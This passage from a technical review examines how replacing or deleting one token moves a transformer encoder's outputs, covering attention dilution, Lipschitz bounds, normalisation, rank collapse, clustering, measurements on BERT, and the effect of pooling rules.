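None of this helps a network learn the task. Chiang and Cholak tried many settings, and no transformer they trained learned PARITY. When they varied the one parameter in their exact solution that computes the fraction of 1s, the cross-entropy oscillated so rapidly around the parameter's correct value that gradient descent would have trouble finding the solution even from nearby.

### Multiplying the logits by log n

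Dilution also causes trouble in a much easier task. FIRST is the set of strings that begin with a 1, so a transformer only has to attend to the first bit. Suppose the CLS position gives that bit a logit of 3 and every other token a logit of 0. The weight on the first bit is then

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + n - 1}$$

which is 0.69 for 10 tokens and 0.02 for 1,000. The other bits have 98 per cent of the weight in the longer string, and their average can outvote the first one. Chiang and Cholak analyse a simple one-layer transformer of this kind and show that it classifies every string correctly if the logit exceeds $\ln(n-1)$. That is 2.2 for 10 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000. Training on short strings gives the network no reason to learn a logit as high as 6.9.

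They trained transformers on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 and tested them on strings of length 1,000. None was perfectly accurate, and the ones trained on length 10 did hardly better than guessing. The remedy is to multiply every logit by $\log n$ before the softmax:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j \log n}}{\sum_m e^{s_m \log n}} = \frac{n^{s_j}}{\sum_m n^{s_m}}$$

Multiplying the attention logits by $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, keeps the first bit's weight from shrinking toward zero. If the first bit has a logit of 1 before scaling and all the others have 0, its weight is $n/(2n-1)$, which is more than half at every length. With this scaling, the transformers reached perfect accuracy whichever of the four lengths they were trained on.

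The remedy works because it breaks the lemma's assumption. The logits now range up to $A \log n$, and the bound on a single weight becomes $n^{2A}/(n-1)$, which doesn't shrink to zero as $n$ grows if $A$ is at least 1/2. A token can then keep a constant share of the attention, and replacing it can move the output by a constant amount. The remedy therefore improves accuracy on long inputs but removes the guarantee that every token's effect fades as the input gets longer.

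Scaling the logits helped less on real text. Chiang and Cholak trained English-to-Vietnamese translation models on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Scaling raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had the same range of lengths. They showed that scaling helps with FIRST and translation, but it probably wouldn't help with PARITY, because the answer depends on every bit and attention weights that sum to one can't be large for all of them.

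### The Lipschitz constant of self-attention

A second line of work bounds how steeply the output of attention can change. This bound grows with the length of the input, which seems to support the opposite conclusion.

Any such bound requires some limit on the inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* explains why, using a case where one token's vector is zero. Its query is then zero, so its logits are all equal and its output is the plain average of the values. If the token moves slightly away from zero, it attends more to some tokens and less to others, and its output changes more the further apart those tokens are. Suppose the tokens are the single numbers 0, 10 and −10, each serving as its own query, key and value. Moving the first token by 0.001 moves its output by 0.067, a factor of 67. If the other two are 100 and −100, the factor is about 6,667. The factor grows with the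 variance of the inputs, so it has no upper limit unless the inputs are bounded.

The paper proposes an alternative called L2 attention, which uses the negative squared distance between the query and the key as the logit and requires the same matrix to produce both. Its Lipschitz constant is finite for inputs of any magnitude, but the upper bound on that constant still depends on the input length $n$. The bound grows as $\sqrt{n}\log n$ when we measure changes by the Euclidean norm and as $\log n$ when we measure them by the largest change in any single number.

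Castin and colleagues keep ordinary dot-product attention and assume that no input vector is longer than $R$, as normalisation ensures. They prove that a single head then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$K \le \sqrt{3}\, \|W^V\| \sqrt{\|M\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n}, \qquad M = \frac{(W^K)^\top W^Q}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This grows as $\sqrt{n}$. It compares the Euclidean norm of the change across all $n$ inputs with that of the change across all $n$ outputs.

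With all three matrix norms set to 1 and BERT-base's sizes, as in the earlier comparison with Oba and colleagues' bound, $\|M\|R^2$ is at most 96. The constant in Castin and colleagues' bound is then about 830 for 6 tokens and 7,500 for 512. Oba and colleagues' constant for a single output was 289 for 6 tokens, but it grows in proportion to $n$, reaching about 24,600 for 512. A single output can't move further than all the outputs combined, so Castin and colleagues' bound also applies to a single output. It is the smaller of the two bounds from about 50 tokens on.

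They also measured the constant on text, feeding extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles through BERT and GPT-2. At each input they computed the local Lipschitz constant of one multi-head attention layer, which is the steepest rate at which the layer's outputs can change for very small changes to that input. The constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, in both encoder and decoder versions of pretrained BERT and in a randomly initialised GPT-2. Going from 2 to 100 tokens at that rate multiplies the constant by about 2.7, compared with 7.1 if it grew as $\sqrt{n}$.

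The pretrained GPT-2 didn't follow this pattern, and its constant could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds for a fixed $R$, because GPT-2's learned position vectors made the typical norm of its token vectors change with input length.

To check that $\sqrt{n}$ growth can occur, Castin and colleagues built artificial inputs from the eigenvectors of the query-key matrix. One token points in a chosen direction, and all the others are copies of a second vector that attends strongly to the first token. The local constant on these inputs grew as $\sqrt{n}$. For the two BERT models, the artificial vectors were about as long as those from real text. For the random GPT-2, they needed a length of 100, while real ones averaged 27.7.

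### Three ways for a small change to act

The derivative of attention has three terms, and they show where the two scalings come from. Castin and colleagues write it for small changes to all tokens at once. If only token $i$ moves, the output at another position $t$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta o_t \approx \alpha_{ti}\, \Delta v_i + \alpha_{ti}\, \delta_t\, (v_i - o_t)$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change in the logit that position $t$ gives to token $i$. The first term comes from the token's value and the second from its key. These are the value route and the weight route from the exact formula for replacement, without the term for both together, which is negligible for small changes.

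Both terms contain the weight $\alpha_{ti}$, so under the assumptions of Hahn's lemma both shrink as $1/n$. The third term appears only at the edited position:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{k_j \cdot \Delta q_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, (v_j - o_i)$$

This term comes from the token's query. When the query changes, every logit at that position changes, and the output moves towards the values whose keys fit the new query better. The term has no factor of $\alpha_{ii}$, so it doesn't shrink in longer inputs. It also produces the factors of 67 and 6,667 in the three-number example. The term is absent at the CLS position only in the first layer, where the CLS query is fixed.

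### One output or all of them

The $1/n$ in Hahn's lemma applies to one output, while the $\sqrt{n}$ applies to all the outputs together in the worst case. If $m$ outputs each move by a distance $a$, the combined change has length $a\sqrt{m}$. The next table applies this to 100 tokens when an edit moves one value vector by a distance of 1 and doesn't change the weights.

| Who attends to the edited token | Largest move of one output | Move of all outputs together |
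|---|---|---|
| Every position, with weight 1/100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| One position, with weight 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every position, with weight 1 | 1 | 10 |

With $n$ tokens, the first row gives a change of $1/n$ in each output and a combined change of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so both shrink as the input gets longer. In the last row, each output changes by 1 regardless of input length, and the combined change grows as $\sqrt{n}$ only because the same change occurs in more outputs.

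The two results even contain the same expression. Castin and colleagues prove that with an identity matrix for the values, the Lipschitz constant is at least

$$\sqrt{n-1} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ comes from the eigenvalues of $M$. If we write $A$ for $R^2\gamma$, the fraction is exactly the largest weight that one token can have when all logits lie between $-A$ and $A$. The lower bound is therefore Hahn's largest weight times the square root of the number of other positions that can give it.

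The worst case therefore changes when $n$ passes $e^{2A}$. In shorter inputs, one token can receive nearly all the attention from every other position, and its combined effect grows as $\sqrt{n}$. In much longer inputs, its weight at each position falls as $1/n$ and its combined effect as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The Lipschitz constant levels off rather than falling, because it also allows for moving many tokens at once, and Castin and colleagues give a second upper bound that doesn't depend on $n$. With the norms set to 1 as before, that bound is about $10^{86}$, which is too large to be useful at the lengths people work with.

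The measured growth, $n^{1/4}$, is between $\sqrt{n}$ and no growth. It could come from a token that completely captures about $\sqrt{n}$ of the positions, or from one that every position attends to with a weight that falls as $n^{-1/4}$. We can't tell from the exponent which is closer to the truth, and 100 tokens is a short range for fitting an exponent.

Attention sinks come closest to the worst case, since they receive large attention weights from positions throughout the input. Replacing a sink with a token that kept those weights but had a value vector of ordinary length, instead of a short one, would move many outputs at once.

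For an encoder with CLS pooling, only the change in the CLS vector matters at the last layer's output. The combined change across all positions still matters in earlier layers, because the CLS position attends to all the vectors that have moved.

### A word swap is a jump

The constants that Castin and colleagues measured on text apply only to very small changes to an input, and replacing one word with another is a large change. By the earlier estimate, two token vectors in BERT are about 9 apart, with no words in between. The derivative at the original sentence describes how the encoder behaves only near the start of the path from one vector to the other.

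The first-order formula can be badly wrong. In the four-token example from the derivation of the hull bound, the replacement had a value of zero and doubled the first token's odds. The formula gives a shift of length 0.19, but the true length is 0.35. The error is much larger when a token starts with little attention. For a token with a weight of 0.01, raising the logit by 5 increases the weight to 0.60, but the first-order estimate is about 0.06.

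A longer input can widen the gap between the local Lipschitz constant and the effect of replacing a token. Castin and colleagues note that if all $n$ tokens are identical and the value matrix is the identity, the local constant is 1 for any $n$. If one of 100 identical tokens is replaced with a token whose logit is 10 higher at every other position, the new token gets 99.5 per cent of the weight at those 99 positions, so each of their outputs moves almost as far as the token did. The combined change in the outputs is 9.9 times the change in the input, although the local constant at the starting point was 1.

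The derivative can also overestimate the effect of a jump. In the example with the numbers 0, 10 and −10, the output at the first position initially moves 67 times as fast as the token. At that rate, moving the token from 0 to 1 would take the output to 67, but the output stops just short of 10. The attention weights must sum to one, so the output can barely rise further once nearly all of the attention is on the number 10.

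To bound a jump with derivatives, we need the steepest slope anywhere between the two inputs. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and Luo and colleagues state the general rule that the Lipschitz constant on a convex set equals the largest slope on the set. The vectors of length at most $R$ form a convex set, so the $\sqrt{n}$ theorem covers word swaps, but the $n^{1/4}$ measurements don't cover them. The vectors that normalisation produces don't form a convex set, because the straight line between two points on a sphere passes through its interior. A bound on the slope must therefore allow for vectors that the network never produces, and a steep slope at one of those can raise the bound for a swap between two ordinary words.

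## Does the shift grow or shrink through the layers?

Every position attends to the edited token in the first layer, so by the end of that layer all the vectors have moved a little. From the second layer on, the CLS query and all the keys and values differ from those of the original input, so the exact formulas for a single edited token no longer hold. The edit then reaches the CLS position both directly and through the other tokens.

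### The shift across one layer

We write a tilde for anything computed from the edited input and $\Delta$ for the edited version minus the original. If we leave out normalisation and consider a single head, the shift at position $t$ after one more layer is

$$\Delta x_t^{(\ell+1)} = \underbrace{\Delta x_t^{(\ell)}}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{W^O \sum_j \alpha_{tj}\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{W^O \sum_j \Delta\alpha_{tj}\, \tilde{v}_j}_{\text{weight}} + \underbrace{F(\tilde{y}_t) - F(y_t)}_{\text{feed-forward}}$$

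where $F$ is the feed-forward network and $y_t$ is its input. The equation is exact, and for several heads we add up their value and weight terms.

At the CLS position in the first layer, the residual term is zero and only the edited token contributes to the value term. From the second layer on, the value term averages the shifts of all $n$ values. This average can be large if the shifts point the same way, and it is close to zero if they cancel.

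The weight term depends on how much attention moves from some tokens to others. Moving that much weight across the hull shifts the head's output by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j |\Delta\alpha_{tj}|\; D$$

with $D$ measured on the edited input's values. The weights change because the logits do:

$$\Delta s_{tj} = \frac{\Delta q_t \cdot k_j + q_t \cdot \Delta k_j + \Delta q_t \cdot \Delta k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

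The first part comes from the position's own query and can change every logit by a different amount. The other two come from the keys. If the edit has moved all the keys by the same vector, each of these two parts adds the same amount to every logit, so they don't affect the attention weights.

The feed-forward term is at most $1.13\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|$ times the change in $y_t$, where 1.13 is the steepest slope of GELU. But multiplying such bounds over many layers gives a number too large to be useful. With all matrix norms set to 1, the attention bound from Castin and colleagues has a constant of about 830 for six tokens. Over the twelve layers of BERT-base, that multiplies to about $10^{35}$, while two normalised vectors in that model, with a gain of 1, can't be more than 55.4 apart.

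### Twelve layers of averaging

We can extend the earlier 100-token example, where each layer adds the mean $m$ of all the vectors to every vector, into a linear toy model of a deep encoder. Its attention is uniform, its projections are identities, and it has no feed-forward network or normalisation. The mean doubles from one layer to the next. If an edit changes one starting vector by $\Delta x_i$, the mean first moves by $\Delta x_i/n$, and this shift also doubles in each layer. The CLS vector collects all of these shifts:

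$$\Delta x_1^{(L)} = (1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{L-1})\, \frac{\Delta x_i}{n} = (2^L - 1)\, \frac{\Delta x_i}{n}$$

With 12 layers and 128 tokens, the CLS vector moves about 32 times as far as the edited token originally did ($32\,\Delta x_i$).

Nearly all of this shift arrives indirectly. In each layer, the change at a position can stay there through the residual connection or hop to any position through attention, with a weight of $1/n$. A path with $k$ hops uses $k$ of the $L$ layers and passes through $k-1$ intermediate positions, each of which can be any of the $n$. All the paths with $k$ hops therefore contribute

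$$\binom{L}{k}\, n^{k-1} \cdot \frac{1}{n^k} = \binom{L}{k}\, \frac{1}{n}$$

and summing over $k$ from 1 to $L$ gives $(2^L-1)/n$ again. In 12 layers, the one-hop paths, where the CLS position attends to the edited token directly, supply 12 parts in 4,095. The paths with six hops supply 924. If we looked only at the CLS position's attention to the edited token, even in all 12 layers, we would miss 99.7 per cent of the effect.

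As the shift grows to $32\,\Delta x_i$, the CLS vector grows too. After $L$ layers the vector is $x_1 + (2^L - 1)\,m$, so the length of the shift divided by the length of the vector levels off at $\|\Delta x_i\| / (n\|m\|)$. The table gives this relative shift for 128 token vectors of length 20, when the edit replaces one of them with another vector of the same kind.

| Cosine between any two tokens | Length of $\Delta x_i$ | Relative shift after 1 layer | Relative shift after 12 layers |
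|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 0.18% | 0.37% |
| 0 | 28.3 | 1.1% | 12.5% |

Between the first layer and the twelfth, the absolute shift grows 4,095-fold in both rows, while the relative shift grows 2-fold in the first row and about 11-fold in the second. When the tokens have little in common, their mean vector is short, so after one layer the CLS vector is still mostly its own starting vector, which editing another token can't change. With repeated averaging, that constant part gradually becomes a much smaller share of the CLS vector.

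The toy model exaggerates the shift because all its paths carry the change in the same direction. In a trained encoder, each path passes through a different product of value and output matrices, so their contributions can partly cancel.

### What normalisation removes

BERT normalises after every addition, which keeps the vectors from growing. For a small change $\Delta u$ in its input, and leaving aside the gain, layer normalisation produces the change

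$$\Delta\, \mathrm{LN}(u) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma} \left( I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - \hat{u}\hat{u}^\top \right) \Delta u$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones, and $\hat{u}$ is $u$ with its mean subtracted and its length scaled to one. The first subtraction removes any change that adds the same number to every coordinate, and the second removes any change that only lengthens or shortens the centred vector. The formula then divides what remains by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the coordinates of $u$.

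If $u = (3, 0, -3)$, then $\sigma = 2.45$. A change of $(1, 1, 1)$ disappears, and so does a small change along $(1, 0, -1)$, but a change of $(0.1, -0.2, 0.1)$ comes out as $(0.04, -0.08, 0.04)$.

*KiteNorm* (2026) proves that the matrix in brackets is an orthogonal projection, so it never lengthens a vector. In BERT-base it removes 2 of 768 directions, so a typical shift loses almost none of its length. The division by $\sigma$ has a larger effect. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) includes the small constant $\epsilon$ in $\sigma$ and shows that the derivative's largest stretch factor is exactly $1/\sigma$. Normalisation therefore shrinks small shifts when $\sigma$ is above 1 and can magnify them when $\sigma$ is below 1.

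We can now add normalisation to the toy model. Once the vectors have nearly aligned, $x_t + m$ is almost $2x_t$, so its standard deviation is twice as large as before and normalisation halves the shift. This cancels the doubling. If we simply divide by two after every layer, the shift at the CLS position is

$$\left(1 - 2^{-L}\right) \frac{\Delta x_i}{n}$$

It rises towards $\Delta x_i/n$ and stays there. In this simplified model the depth of the network hardly matters after the first few layers.

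The placement of the normalisation also matters. *Transforming Rank* (2026) points out that normalising after the addition, as BERT does, applies this derivative to the whole sum, including the residual part. In a Pre-LN transformer, the derivative affects only the branch that computes the new contribution, so the residual connection passes a shift on unchanged.

Suppose, for illustration, that each attention and feed-forward step in BERT-base adds a vector that is uncorrelated with the current one and has half its standard deviation. The normalisation after each step then divides the old content by $\sqrt{1.25}$, so after all 24 steps only 7 per cent of a shift would survive along the residual path alone. A Pre-LN model does not normalise the residual path between steps. If its 24 added vectors are also uncorrelated and each is half the size of the starting vector, the final vector is $\sqrt{7}$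 times as long as the first, and a normalisation at the end would leave 38 per cent of the shift.

But the additions in a Pre-LN model may grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that they do, because a late layer can overwrite the accumulated vector only if its own output is about as long as that vector. If each addition grew in proportion to the accumulated vector, the Pre-LN model would also end up with 7 per cent.

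Whether a whole layer expands or contracts differences depends on all of these parts. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reviews the classic theory for wide, fully connected networks with random weights. In these networks, a number $\chi_1$, which depends on the variances of the weights and biases, determines whether two nearby inputs converge with depth ($\chi_1 < 1$) or separate ($\chi_1 > 1$). The effect compounds, so over 12 layers a shift that grows by 10 per cent per layer roughly triples, while one that shrinks by 10 per cent per layer loses almost three quarters of its length.

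In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) computed exact derivatives for the separate parts of a trained language model's layers. Attention and the feed-forward network expanded small perturbations, while normalisation and the residual connections counteracted the expansion. They also cite work which found that normalisation drives models towards the boundary where small differences neither explode nor vanish. However, they studied a decoder, and derivatives describe only very small changes, so their results don't show whether the effect of a word swap grows or shrinks through BERT's layers.

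### Rank collapse

In the toy model with division by two, the mean stays the same while each vector's distance from it halves in every layer, so all the tokens of an input converge to the same vector. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all equal has rank one. Edits can still matter in deep networks, because the tokens within one input can become nearly identical while the same token still differs between two inputs.

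Pure averaging turns an input of three numbers, 0, 0 and 3, into 1, 1 and 1. If we replace the 3 with a 6, averaging gives 2, 2 and 2. The tokens within each input have become identical, but the two inputs still differ by 1 at every position, and further averaging does not change that. The collapse has spread the edit evenly over the tokens without removing it. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) makes the same distinction between its measure of correlation, which compares tokens within one sequence, and earlier theory, which compared two inputs.

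*The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as particles that move continuously through the layers and attract one another through attention. Its model uses the same query, key and value matrices in every layer and leaves out the feed-forward network, multiple heads and normalisation. Without normalisation, the tokens' lengths typically grow exponentially, as in the toy model, so the paper studies rescaled vectors. When the value matrix is the identity and the query-key matrix is positive definite, the rescaled tokens converge to the boundary of a convex polytope, and for almost all starting inputs they converge to its corners. Other value matrices give different limits; for example, if the value matrix has a single, positive leading eigenvalue, the tokens can gather on up to three parallel hyperplanes.

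The starting tokens determine where the clusters form, so an edit can move a cluster. It could also move the CLS vector to a different cluster, and the final shift would then be about as large as the distance between the two clusters.

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, prove collapse for separate, discrete layers. They measure the spread of the tokens around their mean $\bar{x}$. In pure attention without residual connections, where every position attends to every other, it satisfies

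$$\Big( \sum_j \big\|x_j^{(\ell)} - \bar{x}^{(\ell)}\big\|^2 \Big)^{1/2} \le C\,(1 - \epsilon)^{\ell}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the attention weights, not the small constant in normalisation. The theorem requires bounded query and key matrices and bounded products of the value matrices. The outputs can converge much faster than the bound implies. For example, uniform attention over 128 tokens makes all outputs equal after one layer, but with $\epsilon = 1/128$ the bound falls by less than 1 per cent per layer.

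Wu and colleagues show that the effect of normalisation on this collapse depends on the value matrices, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that it has no effect. If the matrices are orthogonal and the starting vectors meet some further conditions, the tokens still converge exponentially to one point. With other value matrices, many inputs never collapse to rank one. Their normalisation rescales vectors without subtracting the mean, and their counterexample to collapse uses attention in which tokens can't attend to later ones, as they can in an encoder.

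They also tested BERT on 32 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each. With only the attention layers, the spread fell exponentially towards zero. Adding normalisation kept it well above zero in both random and pretrained models. In the complete pretrained BERT, the token vectors kept full rank but pointed in increasingly similar directions.

The forum post *Part 1* (2026), which opens a series on token clusters, found clustering in trained BERT, ALBERT and GPT-2 models on every real prompt it tried. An untrained ALBERT with the same architecture didn't cluster, which suggests that training produces the effect. The degree of clustering varied widely between models. In ALBERT-base, the tokens collapsed almost to a single direction, while in ALBERT-xlarge fewer than 30 per cent of token pairs had a cosine above 0.9 even after 48 layers. The idealised theory requires a certain energy to keep rising,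 but in every model it fell at some point. One possible reason is that a learned value matrix can push tokens apart as well as pull them together. The post wrongly describes all these models as using RMS normalisation, which rescales without subtracting the mean, so its details need some caution.

### An edit inside a cluster

*Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (Gao, Yang and Chen, 2026) analyzes what happens to a small perturbation once the tokens have clustered. In each layer of the paper's model, a token's new vector is $1-\gamma$ times its old vector plus $\gamma$ times the attention average over the other tokens, rescaled to a fixed length. The paper mostly uses $\gamma = 0.3$.

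Suppose $n_c$ tokens form a cluster with identical vectors and give almost no attention to tokens outside it. If we now move them all slightly, each token's displacement consists of the cluster's average displacement and a remainder $\xi_i$. The remainders sum to zero, so the average remainder of the other $n_c - 1$ tokens is $-\xi_i/(n_c-1)$. After one layer, the remainder becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\,\xi_i - \gamma\, \frac{\xi_i}{n_c-1} = \left(1 - \gamma\, \frac{n_c}{n_c-1}\right) \xi_i$$

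For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, this factor is below 1 in absolute value, so differences inside the cluster shrink toward zero. The average displacement remains because every token in the cluster shares it. To first order, the rescaling doesn't change it either, because small displacements of fixed-length vectors are perpendicular to the vectors.

We can apply this to a small edit $\Delta x_i$ of one token in a cluster of 20 that includes the CLS token. The average displacement is $\Delta x_i/20$, and with $\gamma = 0.3$ the remainders shrink by a factor of 0.68 per layer, so about 1 per cent of each is left after 12 layers. Over those layers, the shift shrinks from $\Delta x_i$ to $0.06\,\Delta x_i$ at the edited token and grows from zero to $0.049\,\Delta x_i$ at the CLS position.

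The limit $\Delta x_i/n_c$ depends on the size of the cluster, not the length of the input. If a cluster contains only the CLS token and the edited token, the CLS vector ends up moving half as far as the edit, even if the input has thousands of other tokens. This is consistent with Hahn's $1/n$ lemma because the lemma assumes bounded logits. In the model of Gao and colleagues, the logits grow with the square root of the number of dimensions, which grows with the number of tokens.

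A large edit can have less effect than a small one in this model. If the replacement's vector is far from the cluster, the tokens in the cluster stop attending to it. In a cluster of 20, the CLS token still attends to 18 others whose vectors haven't changed, so its own vector doesn't move.

The stability result covers only small perturbations. In simulations with 4,096 tokens, random noise above a certain size broke a large cluster into many small ones. The threshold depended on $\beta\eta^2$, where $\beta$ is the sharpness of attention and $\eta$ is the size of the noise. That noise moved every token, but an edit to one token probably wouldn't break up a large cluster.

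The model is much simpler than BERT. It has one attention head, no feed-forward network and identity matrices for all projections, and tokens do not attend to themselves. It also applies the same rule in every layer. The clusters are exactly stable only when the numbers of tokens and dimensions both go to infinity; with finite numbers, they slowly merge. Some simulations ran for as many layers as there were tokens, while BERT-base has 12 layers. According to the paper, learned projections should preserve the competition between averaging and selection, but it leaves this to future work.

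### Measurements on film reviews

In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) followed single-token edits through all 12 layers of a BERT model fine-tuned to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced a token with its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, by cosine similarity between embeddings. For each of 500 reviews, they picked the five tokens whose replacement changed the embedding layer's output least, then measured the Euclidean distance between the original and edited hidden states after every layer.

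The average distance grew with each layer except the last, where it fell. The variation between edits also increased with depth. Of the five replacements in each review, the two that moved the embeddings least also produced smaller shifts in the later layers, while the other three were almost indistinguishable.

Conti and colleagues measured the hidden states of the whole sequence, not the CLS vector or any other pooled vector, which makes the growth hard to interpret. Suppose an edit moves only one of 256 tokens, by a distance of 1. If every token has moved by 0.1 some layers later, the distance over the whole sequence has risen from 1 to 1.6, even though the largest shift of any single token has fallen from 1 to 0.1. The measurements would look much the same whether the effect of the edit grew at every position or only spread across positions. They do set an upper limit on the CLS shift.

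The choice of tokens may also exaggerate the early growth. If a token was picked because replacing it barely moves the embeddings, its shift starts small and later shifts look large by comparison. This can't easily explain why the distance kept rising through the middle layers. An increase in vector length isn't an obvious explanation either, because BERT normalises the vectors after every step, although the learned gain still lets their typical length vary from layer to layer.

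The paper attributes the fall in the last layer to fine-tuning, which adapts that layer to the classification task. This is plausible because replacing a comma rarely turns a positive review into a negative one, so a layer that mainly encodes sentiment should give the two versions similar vectors. The representations would then really be converging, because of the training objective rather than averaging. An example in the paper fits this explanation. The vector for "ashamed" stayed closest to its own vocabulary entry up to layer 9, but by layer 11 that entry was no longer among the five nearest. In the last layer, a large share of the review's vectors had the same nearest entry, "scenery". A smaller gain in the last layer could also lower the distances, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

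In a separate experiment, replacing rarer words caused larger shifts. The researchers divided the tokens' log frequencies into ten bins and took up to 50 sentences per bin. They measured the shifts only at the embedding layer, before any attention, where replacing one token changes one position. The result therefore shows that rare words have more distant nearest neighbours, but not whether replacing them also shifts the last layer more.

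Most of the replacements that moved the embeddings least involved punctuation and numbers. The choice of distance measure had little effect on which tokens ranked highest. Counts based on the Euclidean length, the sum of absolute changes and the largest single change had correlations of 0.99.

Conti and colleagues chose nearest neighbours to preserve the input's meaning and so avoid out-of-distribution text, but the method can't guarantee this. For example, the closest other entry to "ashamed" is "embarrassed", but the next is "proud". They also conclude that the early layers are a good proxy for explaining the model, partly because edits move them less. That inference seems weak, since an edit that hasn't yet spread to other positions will cause a small total shift, whatever its effect on the final prediction. They caution that they tested one model on one task.

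### Position by position

*Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) measures how far each token's vector moves at layer 8 of BERT. In its example, "day at the park" is changed to "walk at the beach".

| Token | Shift at layer 8 |
|---|---|
| "day" → "walk" | 17.8 |
| "park" → "beach" | 15.8 |
| "at" | 8.9 |
| "the" | 8.0 |
| "beautiful" | 7.1 |
| "enjoying" | 4.2 |

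The edited positions still moved furthest, but the unchanged word "at" moved half as far as "day". The CLS and separator vectors moved less than several of the unchanged words. This is a single sentence with two edited words, but the effect of the edit spread unevenly over its other tokens, whereas in the toy model they all move by the same amount.

In vision transformers, an input change can have little effect on the CLS vector in the early layers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) tested ViT-B on images with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to cause errors. The original and perturbed images gave similar CLS and patch vectors in layers 0 to 2, and the vectors gradually diverged in layers 3 to 8. Because the perturbations covered the whole image and were designed to cause errors, their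 effect probably grew more than the effect of an ordinary change to one patch would.

Shifts don't always grow through the middle layers. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote program code, for example by changing its spacing, and compared the hidden state of the last token in each rewritten stretch before and after the change. In most cases the two states were highly similar in the middle layers and less similar again in the last layer, nearly the reverse of the pattern in the film reviews. The models were decoders trained to predict the next token, and a change in spacing can affect their output a good deal, while a changed comma may have no effect on a sentiment classifier's output.

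*TensorLens* (2026) measures how far the CLS vector of RoBERTa-base moves when tokens change, but only after the last layer, so its results can't show where in the network the shift grew.

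## Does the pooling rule change the sensitivity?

An edit to one token can move the final vector at every position, and the pooling rule determines how those movements combine. With mean pooling, the shift has two parts:

$$\Delta z = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\,\Delta h_i}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \ne i} \Delta h_j}_{\text{through other positions}}$$

CLS pooling has no direct term, so its shift is just $\Delta h_1$.

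Suppose an input has 128 tokens, the edited position's final vector moves by 20, and all the others, including the CLS vector, move by 2. If all the vectors move in the same direction, the mean moves by 2.14, slightly more than the CLS vector. If they all move at right angles to one another, the mean moves by only 0.24. The direct term contributes 0.16 in both cases, so which pooling rule is more sensitive depends mainly on whether the other positions move in the same direction.

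Let $c$ be the constant from Hahn's lemma and $n$ the input length. Changing one token shifts the CLS representation by at most $c/n$ and the mean by less than $2c/n$. It can shift the sum by almost $2c$ and the maximum by about $c$, however long the input is.

### Four rules and three patterns of movement

The next table compares the pooling rules when the combined change across all positions has length 1. This length is the square root of the sum of the positions' squared shifts.

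| Rule | Only the edited position moves | Only the CLS position moves | All positions move equally, in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| CLS | 0 | 1 | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Max | at most 1 | at most 1 | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |

A max-pooled coordinate can change only if the edited token holds its maximum before or after the edit. In the earlier toy output, $h_1 = (1, 4)$, $h_2 = (3, 0)$ and $h_3 = (5, 2)$, so the pooled vector is $(5, 4)$. Moving $h_2$ to $(4, 1)$ leaves the pooled vector unchanged. Moving $h_3$ to $(2, 2)$ instead lowers its first coordinate by 3, but the pooled vector moves by only 2, to $(3, 4)$, because $h_2$ now has the largest first coordinate. With 768 coordinates, each token holds an average of 128 maxima in a six-token input and 1.5 in a 512-token input.

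The sum is $n$ times the mean, so the two vectors point in the same direction, and the cosine between two pooled vectors is the same under either rule. If a replacement keeps $n$ the same, the sum moves $n$ times as far as the mean.

Deletion also changes the number of vectors. If the other final vectors don't change, deleting token $i$ moves the mean by $\|z - h_i\|/(n-1)$, which is the earlier formula for blocked attention with a weight of $1/n$. The sum moves by $\|h_i\|$, so even a token with a typical, uninformative vector shifts it a lot.

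To compare inputs of different lengths, we need a distance between sets of vectors. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (2025) considers three. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one set into the other when the vectors in each set share one unit of mass equally. The matching distance pairs up the vectors and adds the distances within the pairs. The Hausdorff distance is the furthest that any vector in one set lies from its nearest neighbour in the other. If one of $n$ vectors moves by a small distance $a$, the earth mover's distance is $a/n$, the matching distance is $a$, and the Hausdorff distance is at most $a$.

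The Lipschitz constant is 1 for the mean under the earth mover's distance and for the sum under the matching distance. For the maximum under the Hausdorff distance, the constant depends on the dimension $d$ of the vectors, because $d$ different vectors could each raise the maximum in a different coordinate by $a$. The pooled vector would then move by $a\sqrt{d}$, even though no single vector moved further than $a$.

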